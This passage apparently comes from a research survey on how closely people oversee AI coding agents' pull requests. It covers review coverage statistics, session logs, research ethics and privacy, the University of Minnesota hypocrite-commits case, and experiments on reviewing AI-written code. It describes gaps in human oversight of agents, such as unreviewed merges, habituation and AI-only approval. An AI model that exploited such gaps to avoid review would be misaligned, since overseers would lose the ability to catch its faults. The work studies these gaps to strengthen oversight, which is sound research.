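By these counts, 72.4% of the pull requests received no substantive review of the instructions, slightly more than the 71.9% in the paper. AI reviewers or other tools were the only reviewers in 197 of the 792 pull requests in the last row, so at most 595 (20.7% of the total) had a substantive comment from a person.

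A study of review coverage would count all 949 pull requests in the second row as reviewed, even though nobody had commented on the part that would steer the agent. This happens easily because 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, typically four.

The true rate of review is probably lower than these figures, because the sample excludes pull requests that drew no comments from any account other than the author's. A pull request was included even if its only such comment came from a bot reporting that it had skipped the review.

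People and AI reviewers commented on different things. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers', while formatting accounted for 2.8% of people's and 19.0% of AI reviewers'. Yang and colleagues then had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review 446 of the pull requests. Each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns in the test set. These low rates are weaker evidence than they seem that AI can't do the job, because the agents got no credit for valid concerns outside the test set. The study also didn't test how many of the concerns a second person reviewing the same prose would have raised, and that number might be low too.

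### Whose sessions become public

| Source | How a session gets in | Likely effect on the picture of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | The developer installs a logging tool and publishes its records | Overrepresents people who want to keep track of their agents; omits work they abandoned |
| SpecStory exports | The developer commits saved chats | Overrepresents people who are comfortable showing their prompts; omits chats they left out |
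| AgentLogs | Somebody runs a cloud agent on a public repository with at least ten stars | Includes failures, but omits all supervision on the developer's own machine |

The first two groups chose to let others see how they work, so they may supervise more closely than most developers. This is less of a problem in AgentLogs, but developers choose cloud agents partly for tasks they don't want to watch. A difference between SWE-chat and AgentLogs could therefore come from the people, the product or the task. None of the three covers private company code.

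### One feature with two different histories

Willison (2025) describes how the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used an agent to build an update notice for Ghostty, a terminal program. Hashimoto published transcripts of all 16 sessions, which took two days and about eight hours of computer time.

Suppose a developer worked in the same way, submitted the result from their own account and merged it five minutes later. The pull request would show one author, no comments and no review. Every measure of review coverage would count it as unreviewed, and a study of very fast merges might classify the merge as careless. But the 16 transcripts could show the developer rejecting plans, testing the feature and sending the agent back to fix it. This still would not be independent review, because no second person was involved.

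Suppose another developer asks for the same feature in one prompt, turns permission prompts off and submits whatever the agent returns. A colleague approves it with "LGTM". This pull request counts as independently reviewed, but its log contains one instruction and no corrections. In a real case, the approval may not even come from a person, as Manji found at Bashi AI.

A session log with no corrections doesn't show that the developer failed to supervise the agent. The developer may have spent an hour reading the code, found nothing wrong and typed nothing. Session logs are therefore much better evidence that supervision took place than that it didn't. A study that links session logs to pull requests should report how many pull requests had corrections before submission, human review afterwards, both or neither, and keep those without a log in a separate group.

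## Protecting the people whose work is recorded

Linking session logs to pull requests and reviews reveals more about oversight, but also about particular people. Suppose a study lists one reviewer's 40 approvals of agents' work, half of them given within three minutes, and notes that the project later reverted four of the changes. Each fact was already public on a separate page, but together they form a record of job performance that an employer or client could use against the reviewer. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) calls people in this position "indirect participants". In its example, researchers search C++ projects for security flaws to find gaps in developers' training. If they name the projects, readers can identify the developers, whose careers may suffer.

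The record can also be wrong about the person, because an agent may have used their account and careful reading may leave no trace. Researchers who name people can therefore accuse someone of carelessness without enough evidence to prove it.

Quoting what a person wrote can identify them even if the study removes their name, because anyone can paste the sentence into a search engine. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, cite a review of 727 studies of Reddit, 28.5% of which quoted users word for word. Only 13.9% mentioned ethics review. They also cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61.2% didn't know that researchers used tweets and 64.9% thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission. Respondents were much less comfortable with a study of their whole history than with one of single tweets, and studies of habituation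 need whole histories. Developers may expect more scrutiny of their public work than Twitter users do, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Two studies of AIDev treated privacy very differently. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, state that the dataset has "no personal or sensitive information" and that their use of it raises no ethical concerns. This is reasonable for their analysis of which software libraries agents used, but too broad as a description of AIDev, whose review records identify the reviewers. Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers through the same dataset, replaced the reviewers' identities with hashes (codes calculated from the originals) and reported only aggregates.

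### The rules on research with public records

In the United States, federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Public approvals are not private in this sense, so a university's ethics board will often decide that a study of them needs no review. That decision is only about the board's jurisdiction, and the study could still hurt someone.

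GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* are stricter than many researchers seem to assume. Researchers may use "public, non-personal information", however they collect it, only if the resulting publications are open access. Anyone who collects personal information may use it only for the purpose the user authorized, must keep it reasonably secure and must respond promptly to removal requests. People who approve pull requests are unlikely to have authorized a study of whether their attention is fading, so these clauses, read literally, leave little room for research that follows individual reviewers. Replacing identities early and publishing only aggregate results brings a study closer to complying, but may not be enough.

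A researcher who needs certainty can ask GitHub. *PHANTOM* (2019) collected repositories on a large scale under an agreement with the company about how to do so. GitHub asked to keep the details confidential, so the agreement is of little help to other researchers.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even if they made it public themselves, and it can apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people in it. Data are pseudonymous if linking them to a person requires extra information, such as a key, that the researcher keeps separately, but they are still personal data for that researcher. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling helps only a little here, because a recipient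 can often recover the names by matching the records with GitHub.

The GDPR makes exceptions for research. Researchers still need a legal basis, but they can generally reuse data collected for another purpose. They need not notify every person if that would take disproportionate effort, though they must still protect those people's interests, for example by publishing a notice. They can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the research. In return, they must collect no more than they need and stop using identifiable data once anonymous data would do. These exceptions don't override GitHub's terms, under which researchers may have agreed to answer removal requests that the GDPR lets them refuse.

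Guidance for this field goes further than the law. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) summarizes recommendations based on the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. The recommendations are to seek informed consent, weigh the benefits against the possible harm, and prefer non-personal data where possible. The guidance has had limited influence. Only a few of the more than 100 papers from 2006 to 2021 on the field's shared datasets and challenges discussed ethics or anonymization. Consent is also impractical for a study of thousands of reviewers, so it is more important to limit what the study publishes.

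### The University of Minnesota case

The rules are much stricter for researchers who intervene than for those who only observe. The *Researcher Guidelines* of the Linux kernel community, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, describe passive research on public commits and mailing lists as "clearly permissible", subject to ordinary ethics. For active research on developers' behaviour, they require full disclosure to the individual developers involved and their explicit agreement. Developers have consented to receive patches (proposed changes) sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones.

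These guidelines followed an experiment at the University of Minnesota, in which Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether an attacker could add vulnerabilities to Linux by hiding them in small fixes that looked useful. They called these fixes "hypocrite commits". In August 2020, they sent patches to kernel maintainers under two false names. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the research group explained that it hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because they would then have been watching for the patches.

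*Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board, 2021) lists five patches sent under the false names. The researchers said that one was a genuine attempt at a fix, sent under a false name by accident. Another was meant to be faulty but turned out to be correct, and a maintainer accepted it. The other three were faulty, and none entered the kernel. One maintainer took time to teach a sender who seemed to be a beginner how to repair the patch, and the sender ignored the advice. The board described this as especially hurtful.

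The board concluded that the kernel's review process had worked. But the program committee of the security conference that had accepted the paper wrote that maintainers had rejected the faulty patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs, and that the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims (IEEE S&P, 2021). Even if reviewers had recognized all three faults, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44%. The experiment deceived volunteers and took up their time while revealing very little about how well they review.

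Ethics review failed at several points. The conference's reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and nobody followed up when one of them briefly raised an ethical concern. After outsiders objected in November 2020, the conference asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study wasn't human-subjects research. The conference's committee later found that the board had received too little detail. It also called its own request a mistake, because researchers should get an ethics board's decision before running an experiment.

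In April 2021, the same group sent the kernel a batch of poor patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and began reviewing its earlier work. Kernel developers reviewed 435 commits and found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Other developers had already fixed 25, and the remaining 22 were obsolete, older than the research group or, in one case, withdrawn by the author. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes Kroah-Hartman thanking over 80 developers. Lu told Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, by email that all the patches the group sent before 9 August 2020 were in good faith. Most of the harm from the experiment thus came from the distrust it created towards honest work.

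Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they didn't want it to stand as a model for research on the community. The university got consent from everyone in the email threads before publishing its account of the experiment, although the emails were already public. The conference set up an ethics committee that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university's board has approved the study.

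The conference's committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative. Wu and Lu wrote that they should have sought approval from the community's leaders. That would not be enough under the kernel's present rules, which require each developer to agree. The experiment with planted faults, which would help to separate habituation from justified trust, would also need each developer's agreement. Reviewers could agree beforehand to receive some changes with planted faults in the coming months, without knowing which ones. They would probably read more carefully, so the experiment would overestimate how many faults they normally catch. A long trial with few planted faults can reduce this overestimate.

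### Sending agents' pull requests to volunteers

The same problem arises when a researcher has an agent open pull requests on other people's projects to see how maintainers respond. If 500 maintainers each spend 15 minutes on one, the study uses 125 hours of their time. A correct fix is an ordinary contribution if the researcher has checked it and sends it under a real name with the agent's role disclosed. But if the researcher conceals the agent in a random half of the pull requests to compare the responses, the maintainers become subjects of an experiment, even if every fix is good. The kernel's rules require their consent for this.

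GitHub's terms also prohibit fake accounts and excessive automated activity. Some projects forbid AI-written code, and a submission that ignores the ban can't be in good faith. If a maintainer merges a flawed change, the software's users bear a risk they had no say in. Researchers who only want to know how maintainers treat agents' work can usually study the many agent pull requests others have already sent.

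Sending developers a questionnaire also counts as interacting with them. GitHub's terms forbid using its data to send unsolicited emails, and the kernel community discourages surveys because they take up developers' time and give little back. This makes it harder to check with developers whether an agent wrote a change, or to ask reviewers what they looked at before a silent approval. The kernel community suggests meeting developers at their events instead, and researchers could also recruit through a project's maintainers. Both routes will produce smaller and less representative samples.

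*We do not appreciate being experimented on*, a study of developers' and researchers' opinions, recommends asking permission even when no rule requires it. It found that researchers seemed more worried about privacy than developers were, but sometimes overlooked things developers cared about, such as licence restrictions on republishing code. Consulting developers can therefore change which protections a study adopts.

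### Hard cases

Richards and colleagues collected AgentLogs without asking people to opt in, partly through an undocumented GitHub interface. The relevant clause in GitHub's policies lets researchers use only non-personal information, so Richards and colleagues read it generously when they write that the policies explicitly allow any method of obtaining public data. AgentLogs lists 857,428 accounts of people, organizations and bots by username, and includes the prompts that people wrote. It leaves out names, email addresses and biographies, but anyone with a username can often find all three. Richards and colleagues mention no ethics review and no way to request removal, and the dataset's licence lets anyone copy and republish it.

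Some of these developers may not know that their prompts are public. Pennekamp and colleagues describe a similar surprise among researchers who post papers on the website arXiv, which also publishes the source files, including comments they forgot to delete. There is a good argument for collecting AgentLogs, because it includes the failed runs that opt-in datasets miss, but a weaker one for publishing full prompts beside usernames. Openly released counts would support many studies, and researchers who need the prompts could apply for them.

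GH Archive may still hold a comment that its author deleted the next day, perhaps because it was rude or contained a password. Quoting it would undo the author's decision, but dropping every deleted record can bias a study. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text and the author's identity but still count the record in totals the researcher has already calculated. It is best to check for deletions just before releasing a dataset, because the publisher can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

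Rankings of named reviewers are hard to justify. A reviewer who approved 5 of 17 changes has an approval rate of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 53%, so chance would determine much of the order in such a list. Yu and colleagues suggest that review tools could monitor habituation through changes in each person's comments. Yet their classifier labelled about 60% of the groups of early comments as "later", and later comments are not necessarily careless. If reviewers knew a ranking counted their comments, some would write needless ones, which would also spoil the data for future research.

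An unreviewed merge sometimes contains a vulnerability that attackers could still exploit. Naming the project in a paper would then put its users at risk, and a public list of projects that merge everything without review would help attackers find targets. Pennekamp and colleagues advise basing disclosure on how harmful the finding is, how certain the researcher is, and whether anyone can act on it. Before reporting a fault, researchers should confirm it by hand to avoid wasting maintainers' time on a false alarm. If the fault is a leaked password, they should not test it by logging in.

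### A working procedure

| Step | What to do | Cost to replication |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the minimum | Download only the fields that the analysis needs; leave out emails and profiles | Others can't test explanations that depend on the missing fields |
| Hash identities with a secret key | Store the key away from the data and destroy it when the study ends | Others can't link people to new data or find one person's duplicate accounts |
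| Paraphrase comments | Reword them, then search for the new wording to see whether it leads to the original | Readers can't check how the researchers interpreted the original words |
| Suppress small groups | Publish no figure based on fewer than ten people | Small projects vanish from the results, and some totals no longer add up |
| Honour deletion | Check that records are still public before release; provide an address for removal requests | Later runs give different results, and the missing records aren't a random sample |
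| Report vulnerabilities privately | Use the project's security contact; withhold identifying details until a fix is out | Publication may be late, and readers can't check the case in the meantime |
| Share code, restrict data | Publish the scripts with invented sample data; release the real data under an agreement | Others have to apply for access, and some may not get it |

An ordinary hash gives little protection, because GitHub usernames are public. Anyone can hash a long list of usernames and look for matches. A laptop could process all the accounts listed in AgentLogs in about a second. Yu and colleagues mention hashing but no secret key. A keyed hash prevents this attack:

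code = HMAC(secret key, account ID)

HMAC is a standard function that combines the key with the account's identifier, so outsiders can't calculate the codes themselves.

Even a keyed hash doesn't hide a reviewer's identity if the released table includes each review's project and exact time, because a reader can find that review on GitHub and see who wrote it. Researchers should round times to the month and replace project names with codes, although others then can't check individual cases. Commit identifiers also let readers trace people. PHANTOM replaced the names and email addresses in its published Git logs with placeholders, but this protects people only if the logs don't also contain identifiers that lead back to the original commits.

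A minimum group size can fail to protect people when a study publishes overlapping figures. Suppose one table shows that a project's 12 reviewers approved 150 of 400 changes, and another shows that the 11 who joined before March approved 132 of 380. Both groups have more than ten people, but a reader can subtract one set of figures from the other and learn that the newcomer approved 18 of 20. Studies also need to withhold figures for any group in which one person accounts for most of the activity, however many others it includes.

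Studies of text can sometimes publish pointers instead of copies. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a study of rule files for agents, lists each file's repository, path and commit, with a hash that lets readers verify the content. If an owner deletes a file, the published data contains no copy of it, but nobody can repeat that part of the analysis. The study also reports results by repository and builds no profiles of developers. Pointers work well for project files, but they protect reviewers poorly because a pointer to a comment leads straight to its author.

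For sensitive records, *RiskHarvester* (2025) is a better model. It published the code of a tool that helps developers decide which leaked passwords and keys to remove first, but shares the dataset selectively, under a data protection agreement. A study of reviewers could do the same, or it could run other researchers' scripts on its own servers and return only aggregate results. The second option exposes less data, but somebody has to maintain the servers and check every result before release, possibly for years after the study's funding ends.

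## Comparing public records with controlled experiments on oversight

In an experiment, researchers can give participants code whose faults the researchers already know. When a reviewer approves an agent's pull request in a public project, the record doesn't show whether there was anything to catch. However, an experiment replaces much of the reviewer's normal work with something artificial.

### What an experiment adds and what it lacks

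Suppose a researcher plants a fault in 50 of 100 changes, and a reviewer objects to 30 of the faulty changes and 5 of the sound ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Both figures matter, because someone who objected to every change would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. This reviewer's d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Another reviewer, who objects to 30% of faulty changes and 2% of sound ones, also has a d′ of 1.53. The two tell faulty code from sound code equally well, but the second needs stronger evidence before objecting and would simply look lenient on GitHub.

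Random assignment is the other main advantage of experiments. If researchers randomly choose who sees code labelled as AI-written, a difference between the groups can't be due to the task, the project or the launcher's standing, except by chance. Researchers can also record how long people look at each passage, which GitHub doesn't.

Experiments lack ordinary working conditions. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that participants often review small changes from systems they don't know, for no real purpose and without talking to the author. Participants also don't have to repair the faults they miss, and they have no other work waiting. Most sessions last about an hour, while a maintainer may review an agent's work for months.

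### Three experiments on checking code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI review helps people find faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) and *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check code differently when it is labeled as AI-written.

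| Study | Participants | Task | What varied | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 developers, 72 reviews | Review programs of 75 to 528 lines | No AI review, a GPT-4 review or a complete review | 48 planted in 12 programs |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners from 20 organizations | Review four files of about 77 lines, up to 10 minutes each | Whether a label said AI wrote a passage | Planted, but nobody scored detection |
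| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision | Human or AI label; simple or complex code | Some revisions were incorrect |

In the first experiment, the researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one under each condition. Working alone, developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults. Starting from GPT-4's review, they also found a median of 50%, so they added very little to the 42% that the review had already pointed out on average. If they had kept that 42% and found half of the remaining 58%, matching their rate when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. That benchmark is probably too high, because people and AI tend to miss the same difficult faults.

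When reviewers started from GPT-4's review, they seem to have concentrated on the places it mentioned. Those reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviews they wrote alone. The AI review led people to report more minor issues but no more of the planted ones, and it didn't save time because they had to check its comments.

However, the experiment was small. The published regression is consistent with GPT-4's review halving the odds of finding a planted fault, doubling them, or anything in between. About seven in ten of the faults concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, so the 50% is weak evidence of how many dangerous bugs people catch.

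In the third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that identified every planted fault and falsely told them that an AI had written it. The developers usually reported all the faults. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this review may be closer to what some current tools produce. But this condition can't show whether people would notice a single fault missing from a nearly complete review, which is the more important question for oversight.

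Khojah and colleagues used only code that people had written before October 2021. They showed some participants a passage with a label attributing it to a fictional AI tool, and showed others the same passage without the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) of viewing time for one 25-line passage and 5 seconds (33%) for a six-line one, but almost none for the simplest passages.

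The researchers also measured saccades, the jumps the eyes make between the points where they rest. Shorter jumps suggest more detailed reading. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so the researchers conclude that people spent more time but were no more thorough, even though many said they had been. That conclusion goes a little too far. Reading a passage twice at the same pace would add time without shortening the jumps, and it might well help people catch more faults. The researchers planted faults but didn't count how many of them people found, so the study can't show whether people were more thorough.

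Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore be due to the highlighting or the prompt rather than the author's name. A fairer comparison would highlight the same passage and show a human author's name and a description of the task.

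Singh and colleagues measured mistakes and found that people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, though a small effect could still exist. These results suggest that simplifying code may improve oversight more than labelling it.

Work outside software shows how hard it can be to establish the right answers when researchers haven't planted the errors themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist noted using Claude Code to check several of the AI's claims about code, and another hadn't gone through the code by hand. If a study treats such verdicts as the right answers, some of those answers may come from another AI.

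Older experiments mostly studied people writing code with AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) looks back on an experiment in which 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an AI assistant. It explains that grading the assistant's suggestions isn't enough because people edit and reject them, so many of the assistant's bugs never reach the final program.

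### What reviewers say they do

Two papers from October 2026 report what reviewers said about AI-authored pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human- and AI-authored work.

| Answer | People's pull requests | AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
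| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves anyway and documents the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The second paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines when reviewers would spend time on an AI-authored pull request. Respondents didn't reject such work outright, but they wanted a limited change, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. When a contributor was new, respondents cared more about how that person took part in the current review than about their profile.

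Both papers report 239 respondents from 31 countries, so they probably describe the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. More importantly, neither survey paper includes observations of people reviewing code. The answers describe what people believe they do, or would like to do, which can differ from what they actually do. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, but those 20 still tended to pay more attention to the labelled passages.

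The survey may also exaggerate the contrast between human- and AI-authored work. It asked each respondent about both, which invites people to think of differences, although respondents could give the same answer twice and many did. The researchers recommend that future experiments show each person only one kind of author, or vary the order. One group of invitations also missed people who merge agents' work without commenting, because it went to those who had written at least one review comment in popular AIDev projects.

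### Comparing the findings

| Question | Experiments | Public records | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people check less when AI is the author? | No sign of less checking; sometimes more time | Similar human participation within shared repositories, but less independent review | Apparent conflict |
| Does scrutiny fall with exposure? | No change within an hour | Repeat reviewers approved more and wrote less over time | Only public records cover months |
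| Do AI reviewers help or displace people? | People found no more planted faults and looked in fewer places | Human coverage fell at one company; some open-source maintainers reviewed more | Neither shows saved work; displacement is unclear |
| Does expertise matter? | Years of programming made no clear difference | People with less project experience ran fewer checks | The methods measure different kinds of expertise |

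The conflict between public records and experiments over AI authorship largely disappears if we separate whether a second person reviews a change from how closely that person reads it. An experiment assigns someone to review the code, so the first doesn't vary. In Agarwal and colleagues' public data, agents' and people's merged pull requests differed mostly in whether a second person was involved, which happened in 25.4% of agents' and 48.0% of people's.

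The evidence on the second step agrees fairly well. At the company that labelled AI-written pull requests, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them than on other work by the same authors. In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues, 28 students repaired AI-written code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those told where the code came from searched and verified more, and their mental workload rose. People may also check differently without checking more. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a machine had supposedly written the change.

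The experiments provide almost no evidence about habituation. Khojah and colleagues found that neither the order of the files nor earlier exposure to labelled code affected how long people looked at the code. But their participants saw only four files in an hour, in front of an eye tracker, which can't reproduce the experience of approving an agent's work for months. The habituation study covers months but can't show whether reviewers missed more faults.

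In the survey, people who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust between human and AI work (correlation −0.13, p = .05), but a comparison of exposure groups found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the gap shrinks with exposure, and if it does, the reason could be habituation or good experience.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives better causal evidence about the effect of AI reviewers than the company's records, because the company's workloads and targets also changed as automated review spread. The researchers compared equal numbers of reviews of the same programs with and without an AI review, so the AI is a more plausible cause of the narrower search. However, the experiment can't show whether a team with a bot would skip human review altogether.

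Xu and colleagues' finding that maintainers reviewed more pull requests after encountering Copilot's reviewer doesn't contradict this, because someone can do more reviews while searching each change less widely. One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) raised this risk, fearing that colleagues would overlook a problem because they assumed "the bot would have written it". But developers at that company closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, so they didn't follow it blindly.

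Tufano and colleagues found no significant effect of years of programming on whether participants found a planted fault, but their estimate is imprecise. Ten more years could multiply the odds of finding one by anything from about 0.55 to 1.30. Years of programming also can't replace knowledge of a particular project, and these participants were reviewing unfamiliar programs. Cynthia and colleagues' public data measure project knowledge better, but show only whether developers ran checks, not whether they noticed faults. A useful experiment would have the same people review both their own project and an unfamiliar one.

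### Why rates do not carry over

Suppose the first reviewer from the example above, who has a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, now works on a project where only 2% of agents' changes are faulty. The table compares the experiment with 1,000 changes in the project. The last column shows the results if the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, with a 30% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

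| | Experiment | Project, same behaviour | Project, more reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty changes caught | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Faulty changes approved | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Sound changes wrongly stopped | 5 | 98 | about 20 |
| Share of objections that are right | 86% | 11% | 23% |
| Approval rate | 65% | 89% | 97% |

The approval rate rises from 65% to 89% although the reviewer behaves in exactly the same way.

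The reviewer probably won't behave the same way, though. In the second column, about nine in ten objections are mistaken, which would annoy contributors and waste the reviewer's time. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to object avoids 78 false alarms but lets through six more faulty changes. That may be sensible if the faults are minor, but not if they expose users' passwords. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer made a reasonable trade-off or was careless.

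Reviewers catch an even smaller share of faulty changes when some changes don't get a second reviewer. If only 40% of changes get one, and faulty changes are as likely to get one as sound changes, reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty changes they review will catch only 24% of all faulty changes. Experiments that give every change to a reviewer don't measure this drop.

The faults in experiments also differ from those in real projects. Tufano and colleagues avoided planting bugs that were very easy to detect, such as those that crash the program. In a real project, automated tests and review bots remove other faults before a person looks, and a reviewer who knows the system may spot problems that an outsider couldn't. Reviewers in real projects could therefore find a smaller or larger share of faults than those in an experiment. An experiment's explanation of how a mistake happens, for example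 because an AI review narrows the search, is more likely to apply to real projects than its percentages are.

### Designs that join the two

The most direct way to combine public records with a controlled experiment is the experiment that plants faults in consenting projects. The main difficulty is choosing how often to plant them. Each level of experience requires 385 planted faults, which means 19,250 reviews per level if one change in 50 contains a planted fault. If one in ten does, 3,850 reviews would be enough, but faults that common might make reviewers unusually alert.

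Public records can supply realistic faults for controlled experiments. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned each concern raised in human review comments on real pull requests into an automated test. They used the tests to score AI reviewers, which together solved about 40% of the tasks. An experiment on people could use the same method. Participants would review the original version of a change, and a test would check whether acting on their comments fixes the known problem.

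An answer key from public records will be incomplete, because it contains only what somebody noticed. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to audit repositories and compared their findings with bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any setup's findings matched a known bug, but the agents' other findings were generally real bugs too. A study that counted every unlisted objection as a false alarm would therefore penalize people for finding real faults. Somebody has to check those objections by hand, without knowing which experimental group they came from.

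Experiments also need to account for repeated answers about the same case. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI reviewers on eight cases, three times each. One setup found the fault in 18 of 24 runs and another in 9. The difference looked significant when every run was counted as independent (p = 0.019), but not when runs were grouped by case (p = 0.109). Similarly, if 40 people review the same eight faulty changes, they give 320 answers about only eight faults, so one unusually obvious fault could strongly influence the result. Using more faults would help more than recruiting more people.

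A second design randomizes who reviews real, unaltered changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on over 15,000 changes that a model had ranked among the riskiest 5%. For a random subset, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author before merging without approval from that reviewer or another recommended expert. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

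The trial shows that randomization is practical in everyday work, but its main outcome was a model's risk score, not the number of faults caught. It also can't separate the effect of the extra reviewer from that of the warning. A study of oversight could randomly assign agents' pull requests to reviewers with more or less experience of agents, then follow the merged changes for the same length of time. Other trials at Meta, described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, randomized either by individual change or by author, with all of an author's changes during the trial assigned together. Randomizing by author is safer if a reviewer's feedback on one change affects how the author prepares the next.

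A third design, blind re-review, suits projects that can't change how they work. Researchers draw a random sample of merged changes and ask new reviewers to look for faults, without telling them who wrote the code or whether anyone had reviewed it. Since GitHub keeps the commits, the new reviewers can examine both the submitted and merged versions. If they find 30 faults in the submitted versions and 18 of these remain in the merged versions, 12 were removed before merging. The comments may show how many of the 12 were caught by a person and how many by a bot.

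The new reviewers will miss faults too, but using two of them gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. If they search independently, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two reviewers found 16 different faults between them, so an estimated four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

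Finally, researchers can copy real workloads in experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing the same work with and without disclosure of AI authorship, using a team's actual tools and review queue. To set the workload, researchers can use public records of how many pull requests arrive each day, how large they are, and how often a bot comments first. Participants could review code from their own project for several weeks, with full queues on some days and short ones on others. If hit rates kept falling on both kinds of days while false alarm rates did not, reviewers would be getting worse at telling faulty code from sound code.
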